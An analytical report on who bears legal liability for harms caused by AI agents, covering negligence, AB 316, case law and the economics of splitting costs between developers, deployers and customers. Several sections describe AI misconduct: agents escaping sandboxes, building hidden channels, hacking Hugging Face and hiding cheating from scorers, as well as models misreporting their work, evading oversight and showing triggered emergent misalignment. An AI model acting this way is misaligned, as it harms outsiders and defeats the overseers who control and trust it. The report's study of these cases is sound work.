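American liability law varies by state, but many claims against AI firms will rest on negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises negligence under that state's law as a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A firm can take care only against dangers it has some reason to expect, so a court asks whether a reasonable firm would have foreseen the danger and done something about it.

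Foreseeability also limits which consequences a careless firm has to pay for. If a firm skips a test for data loss and its agent injures somebody in a completely different way, the firm may not be liable for the injury. Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact chain of events. This helps victims of AI agents, because accidents tend to have bizarre details, as the PocketOS deletion did, but fairly ordinary results.

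The table compares the two systems for a person who suffers a physical injury from a defective AI product.

| What the firm knew beforehand | EU directive | American negligence |
|---|---|---|
| It knew of the danger and warned buyers | Liable if the product is still less safe than people may expect | Liable if a careful firm would have done more |
| It knew and kept quiet | Liable | Almost certainly liable |
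| It did not know, but reasonable testing would have told it | Liable | Liable |
| Only testing that was not worth its cost would have told it | Liable | Probably not liable |
| No expert could have predicted the failure | Liable unless the firm proves the development-risk defence | Usually not liable |

The two systems differ most clearly in the fourth row, where the failure was rare and too expensive to look for. EU law makes the firm pay, while American negligence law leaves the cost with the victim.

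Most American states also impose strict liability for some defective products, but courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. If other courts do the same, the right-hand column will apply to fewer AI cases.

Businesses that lose only money are in much the same position in America as in the EU. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from local businesses that lost trade after a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. The car rental firms would face the same obstacle if they sued Cursor or Anthropic. The court worried about where liability would stop, since one leak can cost thousands of businesses a little trade. A fault in a widely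 used model could cause similar losses across the whole economy.

### "The AI did it"

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, which lawyers usually call AB 316 after the bill that created it, therefore covers developers, deployers and customers.

AB 316 stops a developer from arguing that "the agent decided to do this by itself", but it does not make anyone liable, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the agent to do this, and much of the same evidence would support both arguments. The law probably matters most where a firm was careless but hopes to blame its AI as an independent wrongdoer, as it might blame a burglar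 who came in through a door the firm had left open.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for incorrect information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Another page of the website had the correct policy, but this did not change the outcome.

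Moffatt was a passenger with a contract, so the case is limited evidence of how courts would treat outsiders. But the firm did have to answer for the output of a system it had put in front of the public, regardless of who had built it. In June 2026, a German court likewise held Google responsible for the content of its AI summaries. Google both builds the model and runs the search engine, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer.

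### Workday and the employers' settings

*Mobley v. Workday* tests how the law divides responsibility between a software vendor and its customers. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and was rejected every time. He and three other applicants accuse Workday of discrimination. In this report's terms, Workday is a deployer, the employers are its customers and the applicants are outsiders.

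A federal court has allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, meaning someone who acts on their behalf (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). The court limited this to what Workday's own AI does, so Workday is not responsible for a screening criterion that an employer chose for itself.

Dividing liability according to control seems right, since only Workday can change how its software scores a CV and only the employer can decide to require a particular degree. But many rejections will involve both, and the evidence is split between the two companies. The court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and is in accounts Workday is not free to open. An applicant who wants to know why the software rejected them may therefore have to get records from dozens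 of companies.

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's screening tools discriminate. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over from across the country join the age claim, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that Workday must also face claims under Californian law. The court will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a full class action. Even if the applicants win, the result might not help someone whose database was deleted, because discrimination law has its own rules about who counts as an employer's agent.

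### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and there was no customer, so the blame does not have to be divided among several firms. The remaining question is whether OpenAI should pay for a break-in it did not intend.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, ExploitGym's creators suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI gave its agents a lot of computing power and ran them without the safeguards it uses on public products. It later found that the agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had plenty of time.

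The agents were supposed to have no internet access beyond an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a later lawsuit alleges that the agents turned Artifactory into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. It also alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

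OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents soon built another message board. On 10 and 11 July they used leaked credentials to ask for access to private Hugging Face datasets, and uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of servers. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

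The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. The agents were not looking for the test answers, which they had already worked out how to produce.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly the day after.

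Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI to release the agents' full records to researchers and to commit $100 million worth of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, so the figure is not an estimate of the company's losses. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither request. It later gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, well short of the public release Delangue wanted.

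### The lawsuit

Hugging Face has not sued, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, did on 29 September in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing.

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing that access, and by taking data and introducing harmful code. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also argued that making other people bear the harm from unsafe decisions is itself an unfair business practice. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access to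 computers. It is not seeking damages, so Hugging Face would receive no money even if LASST won on every claim.

OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that the lawsuit appears to be the first public case of its kind against an AI developer. No ruling has been reported yet.

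LASST must show that it suffered a loss of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. OpenAI can answer that LASST chose to spend that time. But *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports LASST's argument, because California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue under this law after diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission.

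The word "knowingly" may be a bigger problem. OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done until days after the attack. LASST argues that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's people either knew or were wilfully blind. METR did find that some agents had described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". It is an open question whether a court can treat a model's reasoning as its owner's knowledge. AB 316 does not resolve this, because it only removes a defence and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim.

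A negligence claim by Hugging Face itself would be easier to make. OpenAI knew by 27 June that its agents were using an unauthorised channel to move through its network, and it restarted the tests ten days later. It also knew that models under this kind of training look for ways to cheat. It could have foreseen that hacking agents might escape and attack an outsider, even without predicting that the target would be Hugging Face.

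OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is also its best defence, because it can make one alarm look far more important than it did at the time, as with the soil in Gibraltar. I still think the restart on 7 July would be hard to defend, because the break-in was perhaps an unforeseen failure in May but much less so in July.

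The EU directive would not help Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and its data was for professional use. OpenAI could also argue that it had never put the test system on the market.

LASST's lawyers also helped bring a wider case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen and two other groups on 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It begins with the Hugging Face break-in and then describes incidents at other organisations, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Like LASST, the groups want a court order, not compensation. The most prominent American lawsuits over rogue agents are therefore attempts to change how developers behave, and they leave open who should pay the organisations the agents harmed.

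### What Washington might change

The White House prefers liability to new rules for AI firms. Liability is attractive because the government doesn't have to decide in advance which tests a developer should run. A firm that causes harm pays for it and can work out for itself how to avoid causing more. Eastland's October article described lawyers already arguing over who would be responsible under this approach.

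Existing American liability law excludes most failures that nobody could have foreseen and much purely financial loss. Courts are also slow, as Metcalf found. Safety rules would make negligence easier to prove, because breaking a rule is good evidence of carelessness.

Some senators want to go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push on 30 September for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A customer such as PocketOS could then be liable, as well as the firms that supplied it.

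Two Senate bills from 2025 would divide the cost very differently. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let injured people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit the developer's liability, including caps.

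Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its limits. The professional would remain responsible for using the AI competently. Building owners make a similar arrangement when they give a contractor the results of soil tests and leave the contractor with the risk of bad ground, which is reasonable only if the contractor can judge the risk from those results. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes them first.

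## How much of an AI model's behaviour can be known before it is used?

The RISE Act would protect developers that publish technical information about their models. Whether that is a fair bargain depends on how much anyone can learn about a model before using it. The developer's system card is the closest thing AI has to the borehole logs used in construction.

A test samples an AI model's behaviour on one task, much as a borehole samples the ground at one spot. A geologist can often infer what lies between two boreholes, because soil and rock tend to form layers, but it is harder to infer how a model will handle tasks that fall between two tests. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", because a model that answers expert-level science questions may still struggle to count the objects in a picture. Good results on two hard tasks are therefore weak evidence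 about an easier task that nobody tested.

### Who can examine what?

The developer can examine the most, because it has access to the training data, the model's internal workings and the logs from its own tests. But it can have these records without knowing what is in them. When METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face break-in, the transcripts were so many and so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". Its data also lacked a small part of the activity.

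The deployer usually cannot inspect the training data, but it can test the model inside its own product, and the setting can greatly affect how the model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record labelled the teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore honestly report a low rate of cheating for a model that cheats often when a deployer runs it in teams.

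The customer mostly sees a model's outputs, which can be misleading. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of five leading models on hacking tasks, in which most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent asked to update a set of software tests. It deleted one that it had failed to convert, then told the user that it had converted the tests. A customer who read only the agent's summary would have believed it. But the customer also knows things that neither the developer nor the deployer can find out, such as which of its databases has no backup.

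### How complete are the system cards?

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports that the model tried to escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, in 1.5% of certain runs. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, explains that Anthropic had set tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. The figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't predict how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

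Outside reviews find that disclosure is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not directly comparable because the reviewers changed many of the questions and added new companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they used to publish. IBM scored 95, so a developer can disclose far more than most do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

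Most developers published some tests of their models' risks, but outsiders often couldn't repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had memorised the answers.

Even less information is available about finished products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Firms had published safety tests of the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it, for only four of the 30. The other firms may have run tests without publishing them, but a customer comparing products cannot tell whether they did.

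*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards, the shorter documents that accompany many models. More than 90% covered technical matters, while safety topics often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises many cards for freely downloadable models for warning only that a model "may generate harmful content", without listing observed failures. Such a general warning gives a buyer little idea of which failures to expect.

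*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way of reporting evaluations, warns that a card can score highly for completeness even if the testing it describes was not rigorous. The card for Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's data, may be an example. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) points out that Anthropic reported nearly perfect results on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, without checking whether the model had cheated. When Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes, the average pass rate was 26.1%.

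### A rate that buyers can compare

A baseline report works best when it includes something the parties can count. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, counts cheating by agents. It runs each agent through 25 ordinary work scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

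| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer who chose Gemini 3.8 Flash after seeing this table had reason to expect cheating, and so would have a much weaker complaint about it than a buyer of GPT-6.2 Astra whose agent cheated in a third of its runs.

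The individual rates are less precise than they look. Faisal's margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, or 120 to 780 cheats over 10,000 runs, even if the customer's work closely resembles the test. The rate also measures how often an agent cheats, not how much damage it does, so a skipped formatting check and a deleted file each count once.

Different testers can also get very different numbers. NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench logs. That is a share of all logs, whereas Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of successful runs, so the gap is smaller than it appears. NIST also cautions that its figures are what its tool detected and not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". A promised cheating rate therefore means little unless the parties also agree on the test and the tester.

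Gray Swan's partial independence from developers helps here. The company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers. It keeps its test scenarios secret so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents a customer who doubts a score from rerunning the test.

### When the test itself misleads

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, whereas soil behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is drilling. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 2% of real sessions and of tests it does not recognise. The developer will measure a rate of about 0.3%. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 2%.

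Records of real use avoid this problem, but they are available only after the sale. Zhang, at the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, for example by merging code without permission. At these rates, a team that runs 20 such sessions a day would see one severe case of each kind roughly every two and a half days. A firm that has seen such figures should plan for these failures as an ordinary running cost.

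### Behaviour that surprises the experts

Sometimes a test misses a failure because nobody thought to look for it. In a well-known example, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI.

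The team then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some praised Nazis or said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

A model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the implied intention to deceive the user. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it as safe.

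This result was nearly unforeseeable in the strict sense. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. But the broader danger was already known, because Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that further training could weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data was harmless. A deployer that retrained a model in early 2025 without testing it again would have been careless, even though it could not have predicted this particular result.

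The effect soon became less surprising. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced it to patterns inside the model that resembled a "toxic persona", and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Faisal reports that Anthropic found a related effect in August 2026, when models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

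These findings affect who should pay. Monitoring a model's internal patterns requires access to them, and for most leading models only the developer has it. A deployer that uses a developer's retraining service can test the retrained model's answers, but it cannot look inside the model for the persona. However, the deployer chooses the training data, so if it trains on flawed code in 2026 and ends up with a hostile chatbot, it can no longer say that no expert could have predicted it.

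### When does a surprise stop being one?

A developer can already know about a failure that surprises its customer. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator might consider a problem. The incidents included escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitoring, and many had not become public.

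The total may overstate the problem. Some of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some were failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Developers also run huge numbers of tests. A model that misbehaves in 1.5% of a million runs produces 15,000 incidents, many of which could be the same failure repeated.

Even so, these records could make it hard for a developer to claim that it didn't foresee a failure. After an accident, a lawyer who obtained tens of thousands of incident reports would probably find one that looked like a warning. The developer could fairly reply that nobody can treat every odd transcript as a prediction. A sensible compromise is to ask whether the developer had seen the same kind of failure repeatedly, or once with obviously serious consequences. A developer shouldn't escape liability by leaving its logs unread,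 because that would reward firms for not looking.

Customers and deployers can also learn from public reports. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, including 622 about destructive actions and 49 about misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI model sorted them into categories, so they are weak evidence of what happened in any one case. They are still decent evidence that the public has had warning of such failures.

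Jurors may be even less sympathetic to a firm that says it was surprised. Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If everybody knows that agents do unexpected things, a juror can conclude that a careful firm would have anticipated some such behaviour.

That reasoning is somewhat persuasive where a precaution works against failures that nobody can describe in advance, though taken too far it would turn negligence into strict liability. Mills quotes several executives who doubt that a complete list of possible misbehaviour is achievable, and none who think it is. A firm can still limit which systems an agent can reach and monitor what the agent does. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, includes cases of agents deceiving their users, but in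 none of them an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught every one, although at PocketOS it would have had to work within nine seconds.

### Where the comparison with ground breaks down

The developer made the model, unlike the ground under a building site, which nobody made. This is a reason to move the cost of bad model behaviour towards the developer, much as the US government had to answer for the sewer it specified in Spearin. A developer that pays for a deletion also has a reason to train its next model differently, whereas an owner who pays for rock does not make the next site any softer. The argument is weaker if the deployer has retrained the model, as Betley's team did, and it does not cover the customer's choice of what to connect to the model.

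Models also change after they are assessed. The cheating rate that Gray Swan reported for Claude Opus fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, but the next update could as easily raise it. If a developer or deployer replaces the model without asking the customer, whichever of them made the change should bear the cost of any new misbehaviour. If a customer refuses an update that would have prevented the failure, the customer should bear the cost. A developer can often repair a flaw for everybody once it knows about it, so its excuse gets weaker the longer it waits.

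When one flaw can reach every customer at once, the developer is less able to cover the losses but can prevent them all with one repair. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If the failures are independent, total losses average $1 million a year and would exceed $2 million less than once in 500 years. If a single flaw hits everybody together, there are no losses in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average is the same, but a developer that could easily pay $1 million every year might not survive a $100 million loss. This limits how much one firm can credibly promise to bear, so some of the loss moves back to customers or to anyone with large enough reserves. The developer's ability to prevent every loss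 is still a strong reason to leave it a substantial share.

Attackers look for the weakest part of a model. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In November's contest, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also reuse what works. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked against other models.

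A failure rate measured in ordinary use badly understates the danger from a determined attacker. The attacker ought to pay for the damage but often can't be found. Developers and deployers can watch for attacks across many customers and block the ones that work, so they should bear more of the cost of these attacks. A customer should still bear some of the cost if it let an agent that had its database password read messages from strangers.

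The last difference is that an AI failure often harms outsiders. A contractor who takes on the risk of hitting rock can charge for it, and an owner who takes it on can expect lower bids. But the driver at the rental counter got no discount for the risk that an AI agent would delete the booking. If the firms divide the cost among themselves, in whatever shares, the outsider no longer bears it.

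## Which split gives each firm a reason to invest in safety?

Once the firms have to compensate outsiders, the way they divide the bill affects how often outsiders get hurt, because a firm that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to prevent it. But a developer and a deployer can often each help prevent the same failure, and splitting the bill can leave both with too little reason to act.

### The basic model of accident law

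Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the economic theory that grew out of this idea.

Suppose the developer spends x on precautions and the deployer spends y. The chance of harm is p(x, y), which falls as either firm spends more, and the size of the harm is H. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

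x + y + p(x, y)H

At some point, spending another dollar on care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. The firms should stop there, even if spending more would make accidents rarer. The expected harm that remains is the residual risk.

A firm that bears all of H will itself take the right amount of care, because it pays for its precautions and gets their full benefit. A firm that bears a quarter of H gets only a quarter of that benefit, so it will turn down any precaution that prevents less than four dollars of harm for each dollar spent.

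Suppose an AI agent has a 4% chance of causing an outsider $1 million of harm. The developer could spend $6,000 on extra safety training, and the deployer could spend $5,000 on an approval step for dangerous commands. Each precaution halves the chance of harm, whatever the other firm does.

If neither firm takes its precaution, the expected harm is $40,000. The developer's precaution alone brings the total cost to $26,000, made up of $6,000 for training and $20,000 of expected harm. The deployer's precaution alone brings it to $25,000. If both firms act, they spend $11,000 and the expected harm falls to $10,000. That total of $21,000 is the lowest of the four, so both precautions are worth taking.

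If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it does the training, because spending $6,000 saves it $20,000. The deployer doesn't add the approval step, because it pays for none of the harm. If the deployer has to pay for all the harm instead, it adds the approval step and the developer skips the training.

An equal split sounds like a sensible compromise, but it does no better. Once the deployer has added its approval step, the training would prevent another $10,000 of expected harm, and the developer would save only half of that. It won't spend $6,000 to save $5,000. The deployer, on the other hand, saves $10,000 from its approval step if the developer does nothing and exactly $5,000 if the developer acts, so it never loses by adding the step. The outsider gets the deployer's precaution and not the developer's. (In the $5,000 case the deployer only breaks even, so it might leave the work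 to a developer that had already acted. There would still be only one precaution.)

No other percentage split would lead both firms to take their precautions, because the developer would have to bear at least 60% of the harm and the deployer at least 50%, which adds up to 110%.

Both firms can have a reason to invest in safety if the split depends on what they did. Suppose the deployer pays for all the harm if it skipped its approval step, and the developer pays otherwise. The deployer can spend $5,000 on the step and owe nothing for harm, or skip it and face an expected bill of at least $20,000, so it adds the step. The developer then has to pay for any remaining harm. Spending $6,000 on training cuts its expected bill from $20,000 to $10,000, so it does the training.

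| Who pays for the harm | Precautions taken | Developer's expected cost | Deployer's expected cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider | Neither | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| The developer | Developer's | $26,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| The deployer | Deployer's | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Half each | Deployer's | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| The deployer if it skipped its precaution, otherwise the developer | Both | $16,000 | $5,000 | $21,000 |

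The reverse rule, under which the developer pays if it skipped its training and the deployer pays otherwise, would also produce both precautions. The choice between the two rules depends mainly on what a court can check. Logs can show whether an approval step was switched on, but a judge would find it much harder to tell whether a developer chose its training data well or assigned good engineers. A firm has a reason to take precautions that nobody can check only if it pays for the remaining harm. This favours giving the deployer specific duties and making the developer pay for the rest of the harm, unless the deployer has retrained the model and made those hard-to-check choices itself.

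The rule can work even if the court is fairly unreliable. In this example, both firms still take their precautions as long as the court is right more than 60% of the time about whether the deployer took its own. But someone has to specify the deployer's precaution beforehand. That is feasible for approval steps and access limits, which help against many failures, but not for a precaution against a particular failure that nobody has imagined.

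A liability cap can easily remove the developer's financial reason to invest in safety under this rule. If a contract limits the developer's final share of the loss to less than $600,000, the training no longer pays for itself. With a cap of $12,000, about what the developer in the earlier example earned from one customer in a year, the training would save it $120.

Sometimes the customer is the lowest-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the $1 million harm is the loss of a customer's database, and a separate backup costing $1,000 would reduce it to $200,000. The backup alone lowers the total cost to $9,000. Neither firm's precaution is then worth buying, because each would prevent at most $4,000 of expected harm. If the customer could recover the full $1 million without a backup, it might not make one, so its compensation should exclude the $800,000 that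 the backup would have saved.

### When firms can bargain around the rule

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain at no cost, they will reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes liable. Suppose the deployer in the example is liable for everything. The developer's training would save the deployer $10,000 and cost the developer $6,000. If the deployer pays the developer $8,000 for the training, each is $2,000 better off and both precautions protect the outsider. If the developer were liable instead, it could pay the deployer to add the approval step.

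The outsider takes no part in the firms' bargain. If neither firm were liable, the outsider would have to find both of them before the accident and pay them to be careful. It would be absurd to expect that of a driver with a rental booking, so the law has to make someone in the chain liable for the harm. Coase argues only that it may not matter much which firm that is.

AI firms often bargain under much worse conditions than Coase assumed. A deployer that pays for extra safety training can't easily tell whether the developer did it properly. A company spending $200 a month accepts the standard terms. Extra safety training also benefits every deployer that uses the model, so each would rather let the others pay for it.

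### Does a developer get paid for making its model safer?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that sells access to several competing deployers. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, which in this model means collecting data for safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides how much safety data to collect for itself, and finally decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the agencies money and initially cost the developer nothing. But the developer still has a reason to invest, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

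An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the agency's own safety data and n is the developer's. More data reduces the second term, though each addition helps less than the last. The first term, a, includes the costs that data can't remove. The exponent ρ is less than one because the developer's general data is less useful for travel bookings than the agency's own, but the developer's data helps every agency at once.

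Competition among the agencies is good for safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The developer, however, may spend too little on safety. It pays for this work before it negotiates any fees, and each negotiation gives it only part of what the work is worth to the agency. Together, the agencies would pay for more, but they bargain one at a time, so they never make that offer.

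Suppose the developer charges a subscription and gets half the gains from each deal, and ρ is also one half. If the agencies also collect some data, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, so accidents don't become more common. But each agency pays for work that the developer could have done once for all of them.

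In the model, the developer invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges for each unit of text, because a fee on every use raises the agencies' costs and leaves less profit to share. Many developers charge by the unit of text, so if the model is right, their pricing weakens their reason to invest in safety.

The main model assumes that the developer isn't liable for accidents. An appendix drops this assumption and finds that new liability has two opposing effects on investment. It makes accidents more expensive, so preventing them is worth more. But it also makes the product less profitable, so firms sell less of it and gain less from improving it.

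New liability can raise or lower the firms' investment in safety, depending on how much safety training can reduce the added cost. In the formulas, investment rises and falls with the avoidable accident cost multiplied by the margin between the most a buyer would pay and the unavoidable costs. If new liability doubles the avoidable cost and cuts the margin by 10%, their product rises by 80% and the firms invest more. But if most of the new liability is for failures that training can't prevent, it might raise the avoidable cost by only 5% while still cutting the margin by 10%. Their product then falls by 5.5%, and the firms invest less.

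Liability for unforeseeable failures looks more like the second case. If no training could have prevented a failure, making the developer pay for it works like a tax on selling the model. There may still be good reasons for the tax, such as compensating the victim, but it won't make the developer train the model more carefully. (The appendix leaves out the possibility that the developer could learn about new dangers by looking for them.)

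In the same appendix, safety doesn't change if a regulator moves some existing liability from the agencies to the developer. The developer raises its fees to match, and everyone invests and earns the same as before. This is close to Coase's result. The split made a big difference in the worked example because each firm there decides alone, whereas in the appendix the developer and each agency can agree on the agency's safety work as well as the fee. The legal split therefore matters most for precautions that a contract can't specify or a buyer can't check.

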